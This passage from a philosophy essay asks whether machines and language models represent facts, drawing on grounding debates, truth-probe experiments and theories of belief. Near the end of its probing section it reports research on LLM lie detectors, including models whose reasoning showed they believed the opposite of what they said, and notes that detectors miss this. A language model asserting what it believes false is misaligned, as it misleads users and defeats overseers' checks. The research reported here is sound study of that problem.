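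*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a discussion of Haugeland's book *Having Thought*, gives a more ordinary example. Suppose you see a deer in the distance, and as you get closer you see a cow. These sightings conflict only because you hold that deer don't turn into cows. Since you have more sightings of a cow, you reject the sighting of a deer. You also have to stick to your principle, because if you gave it up whenever it caused a conflict, no sighting could show that another was mistaken. So commitment helps to explain how looking at an animal can show that you were wrong about it. The link between commitment and meaning is therefore much clearer than the one claimed between feelings and meaning.

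The same discussion argues that Haugeland makes the principles immune to error. If everything we call a cat had always been a robot, he would have to say that there had never been any cats, when it seems more natural to say that we had been wrong about cats. Similarly, if being rational were part of having beliefs, as the rules are part of chess, nobody could have inconsistent beliefs, yet nearly everyone does. A sensible version of the proposal must allow for people whose commitment to consistency is uneven, which makes it harder to exclude a machine on the same grounds.

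The self-correcting box does much of what the argument requires. It keeps its rule that Nigeria has one capital and lets several news reports override the old entry. It resembles, in this respect, the perfect robot whose opinions Haugeland was inclined to count as its own in 1981. But by 2006 he was "quite confident" that computers can't take responsibility. He says a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority, whereas a person can refuse to follow a rule.

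Haugeland considers the reply that someone who refuses out of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule, and calls it "absurd, and even vile". This shows how strongly he feels but doesn't rebut the reply. Bo's nerve cells follow the laws of physics, so if refusing a rule means escaping everything that determines what one does, it is doubtful that Bo can do it. If it means disregarding an instruction because something else is more important, a programmer could build a robot that does it.

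If commitment is a matter of what something does when its findings conflict, we can check for it, but we have no reason to think machines can't have it. If it is an inner concern that needn't show in anything a person does, Haugeland hasn't told us how to find it, and it may just be consciousness.

Infants don't try to reconcile conflicting theories, and a pupil who repeats a fact by rote may shrug when someone corrects him. Haugeland also asks for a deeper responsibility, a readiness to give up a whole way of understanding something when honest efforts to save it fail. Few people ever do this, and he requires it only "at least sometimes and in some people". Perhaps, then, the pupil's words can be about the world because other people take responsibility for the theories behind them. But if the pupil can rely on other people for this, it isn't obvious why box B can't.

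In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher develop Haugeland's idea in a way that could include the box. Thoughts interact, unlike symbols in a book, but Adams and Maher think the system as a whole must also take responsibility for what its symbols do. They allow that such a system can extend beyond a person's body, as when a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook to remember addresses. If Bo checked box B every day, relied on it and corrected its mistakes, the two together might qualify even if the box alone didn't.

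Toribio also revises Haugeland's account, in a way that seems to fit both the infant and the box better. She distinguishes malfunction from two kinds of mistake that a properly working system can make: "mindless misrepresentation", for which it can't be held responsible, and "cognitive error", for which it can. A blown bulb in box B would be a malfunction. If the database box still turns on the red light for Lagos in 1992, that looks like mindless misrepresentation, and so does an infant's attempt to pick up a toy from a picture. If Bo reads about the move to Abuja and carelessly goes on saying Lagos, he has made a cognitive error. On this view, a machine that can't be held responsible for its mistakes could still be wrong about Nigeria, provided that its entries are about Nigeria.

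## Whether a system that has met only sentences can represent the world

Bo has presumably swum in the sea, looked at animals and walked around a capital city. Box B has no senses and has only ever received strings of symbols. Many people think this makes its verdicts hollow. If the box's symbols connect only with one another, they are not about whales or Nigeria, however well the box arranges them.

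### The dictionary and the octopus

Suppose you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in other Chinese words. You could follow the definitions for years without finding out which word means "horse". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding a symbol means connecting it to what it is about through something other than more symbols. Not every word has to be grounded directly. A child who has never seen a whale can learn that it is a huge animal that lives in the sea and breathes air, because she has experienced animals, the sea and breathing. Box B has no directly grounded words to start from.

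*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller 2020) raises the problem for language models, which learn by predicting pieces of text. It imagines two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it finds patterns in the messages and learns to predict one castaway's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes that castaway's place. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, it can only say something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what coconuts and rope are. It also can't help when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

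Bender and Koller's story relies on their definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. The relation consists of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* an intention, and to understand *e* is to recover *i*. A system that learns only from text is given the expressions without the intentions, so they conclude that it can't learn how the two go together, no matter how much text it gets.

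The argument combines a prediction with a claim about meaning. The prediction, which follows Haugeland's "poor substitute" strategy, is that such a system will eventually give answers that reveal its lack of understanding. When Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the claim about meaning can't depend on bad answers. Their success doesn't refute the argument, though, because it covers only systems that learn from text prediction alone, and today's chatbots have also learned from people's ratings and often from pictures.

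That claim is too quick, because a learner may be able to work out what the data leave out. Haugeland's six lines of coded arithmetic came without a key, but someone who knew arithmetic could find one. The octopus knows about hunger, danger, rocks and fish, and the castaways presumably mention all of these. If it is as clever as the story requires, it might notice that their words fit together in the same way as things in its own life. A language model doesn't seem to have such a life to compare the words with, so this reply works better for the octopus than for the model.

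### Helen Keller at the pump

William Rapaport, an American philosopher and computer scientist, argues that a system can understand without reaching outside its own symbols. His main example, in *How Helen Keller Used Syntactic Semantics to Escape from a Chinese Room* (2006), is Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. When she was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of her hands under a water pump and spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other. Keller had copied such finger movements before, but she only then realised that they named the water running over her hand.

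Rapaport's argument goes roughly like this:

1. To learn what a word means is to connect it with something else.
2. Water never enters Keller's mind. She has an inner symbol that the water causes and another that the finger-spelling causes.
3. So when she learned what the word meant, she connected two of her own inner symbols.
4. Connections among the symbols of a single system are syntax.
5. So syntax can be enough for understanding.

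He adds that people usually understand something new by matching it with something they already understand. This matching can't go on forever, and he thinks it ends in a system that people understand simply by being used to how its symbols go together.

Rapaport's description fits Bo as well as Keller, since Bo's nerve cells never touch a whale. But water running over Keller's hand caused one of her two symbols. A machine that has received only sentences has inner states for the word "water" and the words associated with it, but none that water caused in this way. So the example suggests that a machine with a sense of touch could do what Keller did, but it is weaker evidence about box B.

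Relations among symbols also don't determine what the symbols are about. People on Twin Earth could write the same sentences about schmorses as we write about horses, and a machine that learned from their libraries could end up with the same inner relations as one that learned from ours. If the first machine's word is about schmorses and the second's is about horses, something outside those relations must make the difference. This is a problem for conceptual role semantics, the view that a symbol's meaning comes from its role among other symbols. Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that defenders of this view can add a separate account of reference or count a symbol's connections to the outside world as part of its role. Either way, they give up the idea that inner relations alone determine meaning.

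### Words on loan from other speakers

Perhaps other people can supply the missing connection. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" was still about elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people can tell them apart. Many of Bo's words work the same way. He can be wrong about Nigeria's capital even if he has never been there.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply the idea to language models. According to Harding, they argue that the tasks models perform make the models members of the right sort of linguistic community, so their words refer to what ours do. If so, "Lagos" in a chatbot's answer refers to Lagos for much the same reason as it does when Bo says it.

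It is hard to say what membership in a language community requires. Someone who picks up the word "elm" in conversation normally means to use it as other speakers do, whereas a canyon can echo the word without becoming a member. If membership requires intentions, whether language models qualify depends on the disputed question of whether they have any. If it requires only using words in the right ways, models may qualify, and so may box B. Even then, membership would tell us what the machine's words refer to, but not whether any state inside it stands for a fact.

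### Looking for truth inside a language model

Researchers have therefore looked inside language models for something that separates true sentences from false ones, as the red light does for box B. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a system might predict text better if it kept track of what is true, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies. They are replying to critics who think the search is hopeless because a model only predicts which words come next. In their view, this objection confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that models must track truth, and they think only experiments can show whether models do.

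In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate pieces of writing and doesn't directly represent the world. What people write depends a good deal on how things are, so this could be true of the model as a whole even if one part of it tracks facts.

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn updates every token's list using the lists for the tokens before it. The list for the last token can therefore hold information about the whole sentence.

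A probe is a separate and much simpler program that receives only this list and has to tell whether the sentence was true. Researchers train it on sentences whose truth they know and then test it on others. The simplest probes are linear. Such a probe multiplies each number in the list (*h*₁, *h*₂ and so on) by a fixed weight and classifies the sentence as true if the total

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

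is above zero. For a fairly small model, *n* might be 4,096. Geometrically, the weights pick out a direction, and researchers call it a truth direction if true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested a more complicated kind of probe, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed, on a model called LLaMA 30b. They trained probes on all but one of several subjects, such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and tested them on the subject they had left out. The probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of the new sentences correctly, where guessing would get about 50. (The 97 per cent was for capitals, which overlapped with the training sentences about cities.)

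They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on positive sentences scored between 37 and 41 per cent. When they trained new probes on the positive versions of the same facts and on negated sentences about companies, the scores rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

A probe that ignored "not" but was otherwise accurate would get every negated sentence wrong, which could explain scores well below 50 per cent. These probes may have been responding to something like whether the words in a sentence belong together, which is a good guide to truth in sentences without "not".

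Collin Burns and colleagues had invented a method that doesn't need anyone to say which sentences are true. The probe gets a sentence and its negation, and gives them numbers *p* and *q* between 0 and 1. Training then makes this penalty as small as possible:

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

One part of the penalty is small if *p* and *q* add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The other part stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. But a probe that gives 0.97 to every sentence without "not" and 0.03 to its negation has a penalty of only 0.0009, whether or not the sentences are true. Levinstein and Herrmann found roughly this in two of the three layers they examined. The probes had come to detect the word "not", and they classified only 50 to 57 per cent of the sentences correctly.

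More varied sentences can fix the trouble with "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann think a similar problem will remain. Researchers can only use sentences whose truth is beyond dispute, and nearly all of those are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that detected either of those properties instead of truth would do just as well in the tests.

### Altering the signal

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler sentences and also changed the model's internal activity. The sentences were about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. In the two larger models they studied, linear probes trained only on number comparisons classified over 95 per cent of the Spanish sentences correctly. Training the probes on sentences together with their negations also made them more accurate on other negated sentences.

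The probes detected more than how likely a sentence is to appear in print. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though that makes the sentence false. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to detect likely text, it did worse than chance on sentences like this.

To find out whether the model uses the signal, they showed it a Spanish sentence followed by "This statement is:" and compared the probabilities of the answers TRUE and FALSE. While the model was processing a false sentence, they added the truth direction to some of its lists of numbers. Let D be the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE. They measured the effect as

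(D for altered falsehoods − D for ordinary falsehoods) ÷ (D for ordinary truths − D for ordinary falsehoods)

An effect of 0 means that the alteration did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model now labels the falsehoods true as confidently as it does real truths. For example, if D is 0.8 for truths and −0.8 for falsehoods, and the alteration raises D for falsehoods to 0.56, the effect is 1.36 ÷ 1.6, or 0.85.

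One direction was calculated from sentences about cities by subtracting the average list of the model's internal values for false sentences from the average list for true ones. In a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), adding this direction to false sentences had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true sentences had an effect of 0.97. A direction from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, classified the Spanish sentences about as well, but its effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. So a probe can classify sentences accurately without identifying what the model relies on.

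The direction for *likely* text, which came from sentences that don't state facts, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. This seems to count against the claim that the model was using a signal for truth. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and likelihood are very strongly correlated in the Spanish sentences, which may explain the result. They also acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish being true from being commonly believed.

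### What later experiments found

Researchers soon made progress with negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is universal*, separated a direction for truth from one that reverses when a sentence contains "not", and classified 94 per cent of simple statements correctly. Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggested that success with negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe.

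Whether one finds a general signal for truth also depends on which layer of the model one examines. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model, using sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." Their score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false sentence ranks above every true one. By layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they scored close to 0 on negated sentences. In the middle layers, they worked for both. Someone who examined only an early layer could have concluded that the model had no general signal for truth.

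The signal gets weaker when a sentence takes several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. A probe for single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on simple sentences about cities, but a probe for two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. Asking the model whether a sentence was correct also changed the direction, sometimes to almost a right angle from the original. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the experiments didn't examine the text they went on to generate.

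It is also unclear whose idea of truth a probe detects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters who hold false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 answers. They tested eight probes from earlier work, and many failed to pick out the falsehoods reliably, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. An actor who plays a flat-earther still believes the earth is round, and we can check by asking him after the show. With a model, it is harder to tell which answers come from the character and which, if any, come from the actor.

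Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, studied 13 models whose written reasoning showed they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors based on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. A detector that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

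The evidence suggests that several kinds of language model have internal states that correlate with the truth of simple factual sentences across different subjects, and that in at least some models these states affect the answers. Nobody has shown that a model has a single signal that tracks truth for every sort of sentence and stays the same whatever role the model plays.

### When a signal counts as a representation

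A successful probe shows that a model's activity carries information about truth. On some theories, that is most of what representation requires, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that under these theories nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world. But representations can be false, and this information can't be if it is like Dretske's natural meaning.

Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents some property:

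- The pattern carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform its task.
- The pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The condition about use rules out information that only an outsider exploits. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong and a nephew who makes excellent forecasts by reversing them. The forecasts come entirely from what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own bad predictions. A probe could likewise extract information from a model that the model never uses. To test for use, Harding recommends removing the information from the model's activity, changing as little else as possible, and checking whether the model performs worse.

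Levinstein and Herrmann later proposed standards specifically for belief. According to Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a state is more like a belief the better it meets four requirements:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about things the model ought to know.
- **Coherence.** It fits together logically and survives rewording, so "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same verdict.
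- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, in the way that one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

They consider Harding's condition about misrepresentation redundant, because anything that represents truth could give a sentence the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the condition out because even a mostly inaccurate representation can help a system succeed. These may be good reasons for an engineer to drop it, but much of the disagreement about box B is over whether a state can be wrong about whales.

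The table applies both sets of standards to the 1 or 0 at the end of box B's program, to the truth signal in a language model, and to Bo's judgements. Accuracy and information share a row because they are nearly equivalent here.

| Standard | Box B | A language model | Bo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and information | good, until the facts change | good for simple facts, poor for longer calculations | good |
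| Use | yes, it turns on the light | yes, in tests with simple sentences | yes, in what he says and does |
| Can be wrong | yes, if it is about the facts at all | yes, if it is about the facts at all | yes |
| Coherence | as good as its rules and entries | partial | fairly good |
| Uniformity | complete | partial | unknown |

Box B does better than the language model, and on uniformity it also does better than Bo. Its program ends with the same 1 whether the sentence is about whales or capitals, while nobody has found a comparable signal in a human brain. We credit Bo with beliefs because of how he talks and acts. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people can have beliefs without such a signal, and they look inside language models because a model's behaviour gives us less evidence of belief.

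So an objector can't use these standards to show that Bo represents the world and the box doesn't. They also give a defender of the box little support, because even the verdict table, which is just a list of answers, would meet them all if its entries were correct. Anyone who thinks that such a table represents nothing must think that genuine representation requires more than meeting these standards. Harding doesn't claim that they are enough. Her notion of representation is relative to a task that the researcher chooses, and she deliberately sets the grounding problem aside.

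The qualification "if it is about the facts at all" brings back the grounding problem. When Marks and Tegmark shifted a model's internal state for a false sentence along the truth direction, the model labeled the sentence true. The altered state is a misrepresentation if it means that the sentence is true, but it may be a correct forecast of the model's output if it means only that "TRUE" is the expected next word. The alteration has the same effect on the output either way.

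### Whether training can ground the signal

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models can overcome this problem without eyes or limbs. They distinguish five things that people have meant by "grounding", including links to the senses and to other speakers. They think the one that matters is referential grounding, which connects an internal state to the thing it is about. A system gets this connection by having the right causal history with the world.

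Their best candidates are models that have learned from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like those rated highly. Suppose a state that tracks where cities are helps a model get good ratings, and training strengthens the state for this reason. The state's past success then helps explain why it is there, which is the kind of history that Dretske and Shea look for.

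One worry about the ratings is that people reward what they believe and what they like to hear, which isn't always true. If every rater thought that Lagos was still the capital of Nigeria, training would reward the model for saying so. We might then say that the state's function is to indicate what raters will accept. This resembles the puzzle about whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

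Children learn words from parents with false beliefs too, and we don't conclude that the children's words are about their parents' opinions. But a child can find out that a stove is hot without anyone's approval. Some training gives a machine a similar check. Bender and Koller concede that tests inside computer code, which specify what a program should produce for a given input, could partly ground a learner that can recognise them. A program passes or fails such a test whatever a rater thinks. So a model's states might be better connected to the behaviour of programs than to whales.

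Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, rightly it seems, that neither a body nor several kinds of input would be enough for grounding. If Bo attached a camera to box B but its pictures never affected a verdict, the camera wouldn't connect the word "whale" with whales. Their claim that a machine can do without such things is more controversial, because it requires ratings, or something like them, to connect words with things as the senses do for Bo. Box B has neither ratings nor senses, so any connection it has to whales is through Bo.

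Probes can show which states a model uses as signals for truth, and researchers can check from the training records what those states were rewarded for. Box B shows why this evidence may not settle the argument. The scientists already know exactly how the program uses its final 1, and the philosophers still disagree about whether that 1 is really about whales. A perfect probe of a language model, or a complete scan of Bo's brain, would leave us in the same position. The philosophers disagree about what representation is, and in particular about whether being used in this way, with this sort of history, is enough for a state to be about something.

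## Treating people and boxes alike

If none of the proposed differences justifies describing Bo and box B differently, their states have the same standing with respect to meaning. Philosophers still disagree about what that standing is. Dennett thinks that both Bo and the box have real content, though Bo has far more of it. Eliminativists think that neither has any. Others keep talking about content because it is a useful way to describe mechanisms, in heads as well as in boxes.

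### Bars in a field of dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs really exist, and begins with an easier question about a picture made of black and white dots. The picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. If the printer gets some of the dots wrong, are the bars still there?

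Dennett borrows a test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If some shorter description would let a stranger rebuild the picture exactly, the picture has a pattern, and if nothing shorter would do, it is random. For the bars, a shorter description could be the rule plus a list of the dots that break it. It takes ten bits to say which of 900 dots is wrong, so nine errors cost 90 bits. With many errors a list becomes wasteful, but a better code brings the average cost down to about

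900 × (−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)) bits

where *p* is the share of dots that are wrong. Leaving out the few bits for the rule itself, the costs are:

| Share of dots that are wrong | Listing each error | Best code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

So the bars are really there even when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but they are gone when half are wrong, because then no description is shorter than the full list of dots.

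Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind in what people do. If someone throws a brick at Bo, we expect him to duck, because he sees it coming and doesn't want it to hit him. Nobody could make that prediction by following the light into his eyes and the signals through his nerves. (A wish would add nothing to the description of Searle's falling stone.)

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, takes the idea further. Its world is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and a single rule governs every change. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if three are, and is otherwise off. Yet one group of five cells, the glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four ticks, and in principle streams of gliders could form part of a computer. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine that contained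 such a computer would need about 10^13 cells. Such a machine could play chess against itself. Someone who recognised the chess could predict the next move by looking for a good one, while someone who knew only the rule would have to update trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

Nothing in this world is hidden, so the chess player's goals can't come from anything beyond the cells. No cell ever moves, yet it would be odd to conclude that there are no gliders. Similarly, a critic can't show that the chess player only acts as if it wanted to win just by pointing out that no cell wants anything. Still, a glider is only a travelling shape, and wanting to win seems to be more than that. The example shows that the chess player's behaviour contains a real pattern that the rule alone doesn't bring out, but it doesn't show that this pattern is a desire. Wallace (2024) argues that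 even in physics, real patterns only partly explain how things at different scales are related.

### Does the pattern depend on who is looking?

Dennett holds that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different senses might never notice the bars, but the bars would be there. This is his reply to the objection that, if beliefs are whatever makes prediction convenient, whether Bo believes anything seems to depend on the people who watch him. He also compares talk of beliefs with astrology. People who bet on what others will do, using what they know of their beliefs and desires, win far more often than chance, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on horoscopes.

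The reply works for box B, though less simply than for the dots. "Red for true sentences" is a very short description of how the box treats an enormous number of strings, but only for someone who already knows a lot of truths. A stranger who had never heard of whales or Spain would also need an encyclopedia. The pattern is still real by Chaitin's test, because the same encyclopedia would serve for any number of strings, including the ones box A will send tomorrow.

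Dennett does leave the choice between equally successful interpretations to the observer. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have their own interpretation of a woman called Ella. They mostly agree, but sometimes they make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes wrong and attributes the errors to noise. If both do equally well in the long run, and neither can improve by studying the failures, Dennett says no deeper fact makes one of them right about Ella's real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which never really disagree. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can disagree and still be equally good.

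This concession is smaller than it sounds. Brown and Jones can choose only between patterns that are both in Ella's behaviour. Similarly, an observer could interpret Shagrir's electronic gate as an "and" gate or an "or" gate, but not as running WordStar.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett largely agrees with Dennett, but blames the trouble on the word "stance", which suggests that we may adopt it towards anything we like. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes that we should attribute thoughts only when they unify behaviour that no simpler explanation unifies. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical is enough to explain the waving. But if an animal gets food in many ways and in response to many different signs, the occasions may have nothing in common except the chance of a meal. Bennett expects thermostats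 to fail this condition.

Box B meets about half of this requirement. Red strings have no simple form in common, but the box always responds to them with the same light, whereas Bo can show in countless ways that he knows whales don't fly. So even if Bo and the box have the same kind of content, Bo has much more of it.

Some philosophers now use this approach to count minds. When two people play characters in a game, we can explain what happens by assuming two minds rather than four, so the characters don't have their own minds. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters in conversations with AI systems do show many of the signs of having minds, if having a mind depends on how well such interpretations work. The paper leaves open whether this view of minds is correct.

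### Stich's complaint, and psychology without content

The philosopher Stephen Stich thinks that Dennett looks for the wrong pattern. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), first published in 1981, he points out that people, unlike Dennett's ideal believer, aren't perfectly rational. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, Stich supposes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he wants to cheat him or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. An astronaut may send his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. We can't give either explanation if a believer must by definition be perfectly rational.

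Mistakes often have a pattern too, although Dennett could treat such mistakes as noise, like the wrong dots. We rely on that pattern when we count our change more carefully at a child's stall. Box B is wrong about Lagos for the same reason it is wrong about other things that have changed since 1990. We can predict those errors if we say that it believes what Bo knew in 1990, but we can't explain any of them if we say that it believes what is true. Stich is right about this, but the remedy is to include believers' mistakes when we describe them. In this essay he recommends something similar, a "derationalized" version of Dennett's theory.

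He also doubts that evolution would make animals nearly rational. An animal that falls ill after eating one kind of berry may do well to avoid everything that looks similar, even though most of it is harmless. Natural selection would then favour a habit that produces mostly false beliefs.

Stich went further in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, which set out the syntactic theory of mind. A psychologist using this theory pairs each of a person's inner states with a formal object, such as a string of symbols, so that the causal relations between the states match the formal relations between the objects. For example, the states paired with "P or Q" and "not Q" might together tend to cause the state paired with "P", and the psychologist can describe this without having to say what P is about.

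One of Stich's reasons for leaving content out was the case of Mrs T, an old woman who was losing her memory. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she still answered that he was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. Stich thought that we say what people believe by comparing their states with our own, so whether Mrs T believed that McKinley was assassinated depends on which similarities matter to us at the time. A psychologist could still find exact laws about how her inner states affect one another. Descriptions in terms of content would also fit badly for small children and anyone else whose thinking is very unlike ours.

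This theory treats Bo exactly as it treats the box, so the philosophers in Dennett's fable could go on calling the box "merely syntactic" as long as they said the same of Bo. But if Searle is right that people assign syntax too, the strings are no better grounded than the contents they replace. A syntactic account of each box also doesn't explain why the boxes agree. And even if psychologists can manage without content, it doesn't follow that content doesn't exist, since chemists can manage without money and money exists.

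Paul and Patricia Churchland draw the stronger conclusion, that there are no beliefs or desires. Joyce, in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, classifies this as an error theory, which means that people who talk about beliefs are trying to describe real things and failing, as people who talked about witches did. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than "belief" that people will give the old one up. Dennett calls this a hunch. A description of every nerve cell would predict more, but it might be so hard to use that nobody would bother. Eliminativists such as the Churchlands also have to show that beliefs are more like witches, which never existed, than like stars, which existed even though people were badly wrong for thousands of years about what they are.

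### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, accepts that the brain contains the states that scientists call representations, but treats their content as a "gloss", an informal description that scientists add for their own purposes. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises her 2025 book in three claims: no special relation connects a mental state to what it is about, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and people always attribute content because it is useful for something.

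To describe how a group of nerve cells adds, scientists pair its firing patterns with numbers and find that the patterns for 2 and 3 together cause the pattern for 5. This describes how the causes are organised. In the visual system, a more complicated calculation finds places where brightness changes sharply. These changes usually come from the edges of objects, which explains why the calculation helps an animal to see. This explanation doesn't require any state to *mean* "edge". Scientists say that a state means "edge" because they want to know how animals recognise objects, and because saying so lets them call some responses correct and others mistaken.

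Egan applies this to the frog, whose state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Scientists can choose among these readings depending on whether they are explaining the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how it catches prey. On this view, the frog is like Dennett's coin detector, whose state meant different coins to different owners.

A reader of Egan's summary objected that the gloss comes first, since calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation. Egan replied that scientists do start with a question about meaning, but their answer needn't mention meaning. She seems right, since someone can ask why a painting looks gloomy and get an answer about pigments.

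Other objections are harder to meet. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, points out that a toad's nerve cells may represent something even if we can't say exactly what. The same barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but it measures something in each use. Orlandi also asks why the gloss works. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we pick out the state that makes her take an umbrella, and a realist would say that the gloss succeeds because that state really represents rain.

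Egan compares content to temperature. The number 20 belongs to the scale, not the room, but a room at 20°C really is warmer than one at 10°C. If the comparison holds, something real about Bo must make "whales don't fly" a better description of his belief than "whales fly". Egan's view then seems to differ from Dennett's only in what each of them calls "content".

*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if content explains nothing, there may be no reason to speak of representations at all. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies make a related complaint about Egan, who is a realist about vehicles, the physical states that carry content, but a pragmatist about the content. They call these views "uneasy bedfellows".

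Fictionalists say that mental representations are a useful fiction. Orlandi compares this to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets. In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon argues that when we say Tom believes the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03, we pretend that he has an inner notebook with the time written in it. We do this to say something true about his behaviour, such as that he will hurry to the platform at 12.02. Toon thinks the inner notebook makes no sense if taken literally, because words and maps represent things through social conventions, and nothing in Tom's head follows such conventions.

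But Toon holds that public words really have meaning, because of how communities use them. This almost reverses the verdict of the philosophers in the fable. On his view, the string on the copper wire really means that whales don't fly, while the inner record in Bo's head is a fiction. Toon's argument covers only the ordinary idea of representation. He admits that someone might still explain a technical kind, based on causes or evolutionary history, that brains could literally have. Shea and Millikan are trying to do that, and if they succeed for brains, some machines may have it too.

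### Quasi-belief

We can also describe what a machine will do and leave open whether it believes anything. David Chalmers introduced the word "quasi-belief" for this purpose. A system has a quasi-belief that whales don't fly if we can make sense of its behaviour by interpreting it as believing that whales don't fly. Dennett would say roughly the same about belief itself, but Chalmers is only defining a new word.

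Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that language models are "at least quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. "At least" matters because a thing with quasi-beliefs may also have real beliefs, whereas Searle's lawn has only as-if thirst. Bo certainly has quasi-beliefs, and box B has some too. A programmer can ask whether a chatbot quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, and use the answer to predict which commands it will choose, without first settling whether it really believes anything.

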